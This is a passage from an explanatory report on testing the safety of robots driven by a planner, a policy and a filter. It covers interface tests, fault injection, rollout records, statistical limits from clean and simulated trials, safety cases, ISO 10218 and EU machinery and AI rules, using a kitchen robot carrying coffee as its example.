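Conditions also change form as they pass from the planner to the controller. Kim and colleagues propose that the planner label each one for later layers as semantic, geometric, temporal or physical. Their example "avoid the red region" needs a name for the region, a margin around it and a path that stays outside. "Insert gently" needs software that detects when contact begins, a force limit and a stiffness setting. "Upright until set down" would carry two labels, geometric for the tilt and temporal for the period.

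Labels could help software find conditions that no layer is responsible for enforcing. If a physical condition reaches a policy that outputs only positions, and no controller is responsible for enforcing that condition, the robot should not start. Kim and colleagues propose this as a research direction but do not test it.

Even a complete row shows only that the engineers assigned the job to a layer. They need experiments to find out whether that layer does it.

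### Changing the message on purpose

*Fast Plans, Faithful Actions* describes a procedure that testers can adapt. The researchers found that erasing the planned endpoints left success unchanged. They measured sensitivity on 64 stored segments of movement, and utility by running every task twice from the same starting positions.

The test suggested earlier, which deletes "away from the laptop" from an otherwise identical plan, can cover whole deliveries as well as single movements. The tester runs them from identical starting positions and counts violations instead of successes:

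violations prevented = violation rate without the words − violation rate with them

Suppose the cup or the arm comes too close to the laptop in 60 of 100 deliveries without the words and in 5 with them. The words then prevent 55 violations per 100 deliveries. If the count is 5 both times, the policy may not be using the words, or it may use them but would stay clear of laptops without them too. Asking the robot to put the cup right beside the laptop helps distinguish these explanations. If the cup still ends up at the far side of the table, the policy is probably not using what the planner sent.

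The tester should also record how often the robot succeeds with the normal message and how strongly it responds to the images, to rule out the displacement-integrator shortcut. The test also needs enough trials to detect a change in the number of violations. *Fast Plans, Faithful Actions* used 20 real trials per task and method, which would be enough to detect a fall from 12 violations to 1 but not from 2 to 1.

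A second kind of interface test gives each layer the faulty outputs that adjacent layers actually produce. A planner needs only requests and images, so a developer can run it on 10,000 stored scenes without a robot, keep the plans that lost a condition, and give those to the policy and filter. Invented faults are a poor substitute because a filter will easily reject an obvious one, such as a waypoint inside the table, whereas "take the cup" looks like a valid step even when a condition is missing. The planner should likewise receive false reports from real rollouts, such as "done" after half the coffee has spilled.

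Feng and colleagues point out that timing faults, such as lost messages, clock drift and outdated estimates, can arise in normal operation and leave a robot carrying out commands that are correctly written but unsafe. To test for this, a tester could delay a plan by two seconds while someone swaps the cups. When a fault crosses layers, Feng and colleagues want the evaluation to record how far it spread, where a safeguard intervened, what physically happened and whether the robot recovered.

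### A record that shows when the danger began

A developer can learn much more from a rollout if its record shows when a hazard began, which layer responded and how much margin was left. Kim and colleagues call this procedural safety observability and note that current benchmarks provide only parts of it.

Take the earlier case in which the hand carries a full cup toward the laptop at one metre per second while the controller treats the cup as empty. The useful margin is the distance that would remain after a stop gentle enough to keep the coffee in:

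margin = distance to the laptop − speed² / (2 × 1.7)

| Time | Event | Distance to the laptop | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00 s | Hand moves at full speed, stored weight is that of an empty cup | 50 cm | 21 cm |
| 0.21 s | Last moment for a stop without a spill | 29 cm | 0 cm |
| 0.30 s | Filter begins to brake at 5 m/s² | 20 cm | −9 cm |
| 0.50 s | Hand stands still, coffee has left the cup | 10 cm | |

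The filter responded about 0.09 seconds too late. A record of distances alone would show no problem, because the hand never came closer than 10 centimetres. It would also not show why the filter braked so hard, so the record needs to include the stored weight and the messages between layers, all timed by synchronised clocks.

Some measurements must come from outside the robot. If the robot's own data wrongly record the cup as empty, a margin calculated from those data will also be wrong. Weighing the cup before and after the trip would show whether anything spilled. The recording rate matters too. The impact of a cup on a table peaks within about 5 milliseconds, so a force sensor read 100 times a second could miss it.

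### How many clean trials are enough

Suppose the whole robot makes n deliveries without an unsafe event. If the true rate of such events were p and the trials were independent, the probability of this result would be (1 − p)ⁿ. With 95% confidence, a tester can rule out every rate for which that probability is below 5%. The limit is where

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

After 300 clean trials, the tester can therefore say that the rate of unsafe events is below about 1%. At 50 deliveries a day, that still allows one unsafe event every two days. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 10,000, or one event in 200 days, takes about 30,000 clean trials. If each trial lasts four minutes, as in Figure's dishwasher demonstration, 300 trials take 20 hours and 30,000 take 2,000 hours, or 83 days without a break. Twenty clean trials, a common number in robotics papers, only rule out rates above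 14%.

If one unsafe event occurs in 300 trials, the limit rises to about 1.6%. The tester would then need about 470 trials in total, with no second event, to bring it back to 1%.

Repeated trials in the same place may not be independent. Suppose a robot makes 30 deliveries in each of ten kitchens, and collisions happen only in kitchens where a glossy counter confuses the detector. The 300 deliveries then count as only ten observations of how common such kitchens are. Even if no collisions occur in any of the ten, up to 26% of kitchens could still be dangerous, at 95% confidence.

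The limit also applies only to the mixture of tasks in the test. If one cup in a hundred is scalding, 300 ordinary trials will include about three such cups, and three clean trials leave room for an unsafe rate of up to 63% with hot cups. The tester should run rare but dangerous cases separately and combine the results:

overall rate = sum over kinds of task of (share of tasks × unsafe rate for that kind)

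Real planner faults can save trials in a similar way. Suppose a large test of the planner alone shows that it omits "keep it upright" in at most 2% of requests. The developer then gives the robot 300 plans with that omission, and it spills nothing. Omissions of this kind lead to a spill in at most

0.02 × 0.01 = 0.0002

of deliveries, or 1 in 5,000. Each of the two limits has a 5% chance of being wrong, so confidence in the combined one is at least 90%. Ordinary deliveries would have to number about 15,000 to support the same limit. The shortcut covers only spills that begin with this omission, and the 300 plans have to be typical of the planner's omissions.

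### What simulated trials can add

A simulator can run 30,000 deliveries without breaking a real cup. Kojima, Zhu and colleagues note in *A Comprehensive Survey on Physical Risk Control* that developers use simulation both to train and to evaluate robots. If a developer uses the same simulator for both, the policy may have adapted to the simulator's errors, and the test will not reveal this.

Feng and colleagues list what simulators commonly assume: calibrated sensors, limited noise, constant delays, motors that move exactly as commanded, simplified contact and a complete reset after each attempt. On a real robot, varying delays can slow the response to a hazard, and worn joints can increase the force of an impact. The reset can make recovery look better than it is, because a cup broken in one simulated attempt is whole again in the next.

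A policy can also become unsafe when it is moved to a real arm, even if its success rate holds. Kim and colleagues describe one robot that still places objects accurately but exceeds its force limits, and another that still succeeds but has safeguards that now intervene too late.

A simple inequality shows how much a simulated result can prove:

P(unsafe in reality) ≤ P(unsafe in simulation) + P(unsafe in reality but safe in simulation)

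After 30,000 safe simulated trials, the first term on the right is at most about 0.01%. Only real trials can limit the second term. If a tester repeats 300 of the simulated deliveries on the real robot and all of them are safe, the second term is at most about 1%. The total is then at most about 1.01%, nearly the same figure that the 300 real trials would have given alone.

Simulation can add more evidence if the developer has separate reasons to trust it for the quantity being measured. Suppose the simulated distance between hand and laptop was within 2 centimetres of the real distance in all 300 matched trials, and the simulated hand never came closer than 15 centimetres in 30,000 simulated trials. The real hand would then very probably keep its 10-centimetre distance from the laptop. This argument is weaker for the cup's landing, because that depends on contact and delays, which simulators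 simplify.

Simulation is more useful for finding failures. Software can vary the weight of the cup, the lighting and the position of the laptop over thousands of attempts, including some too dangerous to run near a person. Testers can then repeat the worst cases on the real arm. A failure that also happens there is a real fault, even if the simulation was otherwise unrealistic.

### Putting the evidence into a safety case

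A safety case is a structured argument that backs a claim with supporting claims and gives evidence for each. The aviation, railway and nuclear power industries have used safety cases for decades. A claim for the kitchen robot might be that it causes a spill, breakage or burn in fewer than 1 in 1,000 deliveries, in kitchens of a specified type and with cups of up to 400 grams.

| Supporting claim | Evidence | What would defeat it |
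|---|---|---|
| Some layer enforces every condition | The table of conditions | A condition nobody wrote down, such as heat |
| The message affects what that layer does | Interface tests | New wording from the planner |
| The filter keeps to the limits it receives | Proof, with measured detector errors | A cup heavier than the stored weight |
| The whole robot stays below the stated rate | 3,000 clean trials | Kitchens unlike those in the trials |

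The last column guards against a weakness of the method. A developer arguing that a robot is safe tends to look for supporting evidence, and a bad assumption can go unnoticed in a neat argument.

Kim and colleagues recommend two guides. UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products written largely with self-driving vehicles in mind, requires a safety case for the whole product. AMLAS is a method from the University of York for building the part of the case that covers a learned component, starting from the safety requirements the surrounding system places on it. An AMLAS argument for the policy would therefore be one part of the kitchen robot's safety case.

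They also want the safety case to state which gripper, sensors, kinds of object, contact limits, distance from people and recovery procedures it covers. Developers would keep revising it after the robot goes on sale, using near misses, tasks completed unsafely and late handovers to a person as well as accidents.

### Industrial standards

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) revised both parts of ISO 10218, the main standard for industrial robots, in 2025. Part 1 covers the robot as an incomplete machine (ISO, 2025). Part 2 covers the installed application, which includes the gripper, the objects the robot handles, the task program and the surrounding equipment (ISO, 2025). The standard does not use the term "collaborative robot", because developers can validate only an application, not a robot alone, as safe for work alongside people.

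Whether a robot meets the limits on contact with people can depend on what it is holding. Sharp edges raise the pressure on the skin, so the same robot arm at the same speed could pass with a smooth cup and fail with a chipped one. IBF Solutions, a machinery-safety firm, distinguishes quasi-static contact, in which the robot clamps a person's hand, from transient contact, in which it pushes a person's arm that can move away. An annex to part 2 contains limits for both, and another describes how to validate an application that relies on limited force. Both annexes are guidance, although the main text has its own clause on verifying biomechanical limits. The limits don't cover how hard a robot may press on an object such as a laptop.

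Neither part applies to household robots or to service robots in places open to the public, so neither covers the kitchen robot if it works in a home. Part 2 might apply in a factory's staff kitchen, but it does not cover hazards from hygiene problems, dangerous loads such as acids, or an arm on a mobile base.

In 2025, ISO also began work on ISO 25785-1, a separate standard for industrial mobile robots that must actively keep their balance, which would include legged humanoids. Cutting the power stops a fixed arm but makes a standing humanoid fall. More broadly, Kojima and colleagues argue that an emergency stop may settle an incident in a factory, but in a home or café the people and the robot have to carry on afterwards.

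### The EU's machinery and AI rules

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, replaces a 2006 directive. It applies from 20 January 2027 with no transition period, according to Hansato's *EU Machinery Regulation 2027* (2026), a guide for importers. Other EU rules cover many electrical household appliances instead, so the maker of a home robot would first have to establish whether the regulation applies.

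EU machinery law covers complete machines, and the European Parliament's summary of it, *Regulation on machinery products*, also lists safety components and partly completed machinery within the law's scope. The annexes listed by EU-OSHA, the EU's workplace safety agency, include a declaration of incorporation and assembly instructions for machinery that someone else will complete. Whoever turns a bare robot arm into a finished machine must then declare that the machine conforms.

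An outside body must assess products in six categories. One category is safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" based on machine learning. Manufacturers can generally assess other machines themselves. The wording could be read to include or exclude a network that stops learning before the robot goes on sale.

A second law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), changed how the EU's AI Act applies to machinery. The Act's requirements for high-risk AI were originally going to apply directly to some machines. The European Commission must now write such requirements into the Machinery Regulation instead, according to a memorandum from the Northern Ireland Assembly. Northern Ireland's Department for the Economy (2026) says they must reflect the Act's rules on risk management, data, documentation, monitoring after sale and reports of serious incidents.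 EUROGIP, a French body concerned with occupational risks, notes that manufacturers will not, in principle, need a separate assessment under the AI Act.

The Commission has until August 2028. Ståhl and Romani (2026), in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers*, object that this leaves workers' protection uncertain. Manufacturers can rely on the AI Act's technical standards in the meantime, but standards cannot create protections that the law does not guarantee. Ståhl and Romani imagine a forklift whose AI brake fails to recognise a person, with no record to show whether the sensors or the training data were at fault. A rollout record like the one described above would help to identify which was at fault.

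The 2026 law also narrows the Act's definition of a safety component. An AI system has a safety function only if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, and systems meant solely for automation or convenience do not count. A detector that stops the arm when a person approaches would qualify, but a planner that automates housework probably would not, even though the planner's omissions caused nearly all the violations in the earlier worked example. The manufacturer still has to make the whole machine safe, but the new AI requirements may not apply to the planner.

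### What to test again after a change

Developers replace planners and policies often, and each replacement removes part of the evidence.

| Change | Test again | Can usually stand |
|---|---|---|
| Planner | Which conditions it omits, how the policy responds to its wording, delays, alarm thresholds, whole tasks | Hardware force limit, the filter's response to a given limit |
| Policy | Whether it uses each condition, how it handles the planner's known faults, alarm thresholds, whole tasks | Tests of the plans alone |
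| Gripper | Grip and landing forces, stored weight and shape of the hand, the policy with its new wrist view, whole tasks | Translation of the request into conditions |
| Sensor | Measurement error, delay, the filter's margin, every layer that uses the sensor, whole tasks | Hardware force limit |

Kim and colleagues expect general caution, such as care with fragile objects, to carry over to a new robot more readily than physical limits. Distance limits depend on the robot's shape and the calibration of its sensors, and claims about contact depend even more on the particular gripper and motors. Suppose a heavier gripper raises the moving mass from 1 to 2 kilograms. By the earlier formula, a cup that lands at 2 centimetres per second would hit the table with a peak force of about 9 N instead of 6 N. To keep the peak at 6 N, the robot would have to land the cup at about 1.4 centimetres per second.

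Whole-task trials appear in every row because the old trials tested a different robot. Few developers will repeat 30,000 deliveries for every new planner, but they can reuse some of the old ones. They can give the new planner the recorded images and reports from the old trials and compare its messages with the old planner's. If every message in a delivery is identical and arrives when the old one did, the new planner would have produced the same delivery. If 97% of the deliveries match, the developer has to repeat about 900. If the new planner writes "lift the mug" where the old one wrote "take the cup", hardly any deliveries will match and the method will save almost no trials.

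An update can also go wrong on its way to the robot. Feng and colleagues mention damaged files, incompatible versions and configuration errors. Before it starts, a robot could check the versions of its planner, policy and filter against a list of tested combinations, and return to the last tested combination if its current one is not listed.
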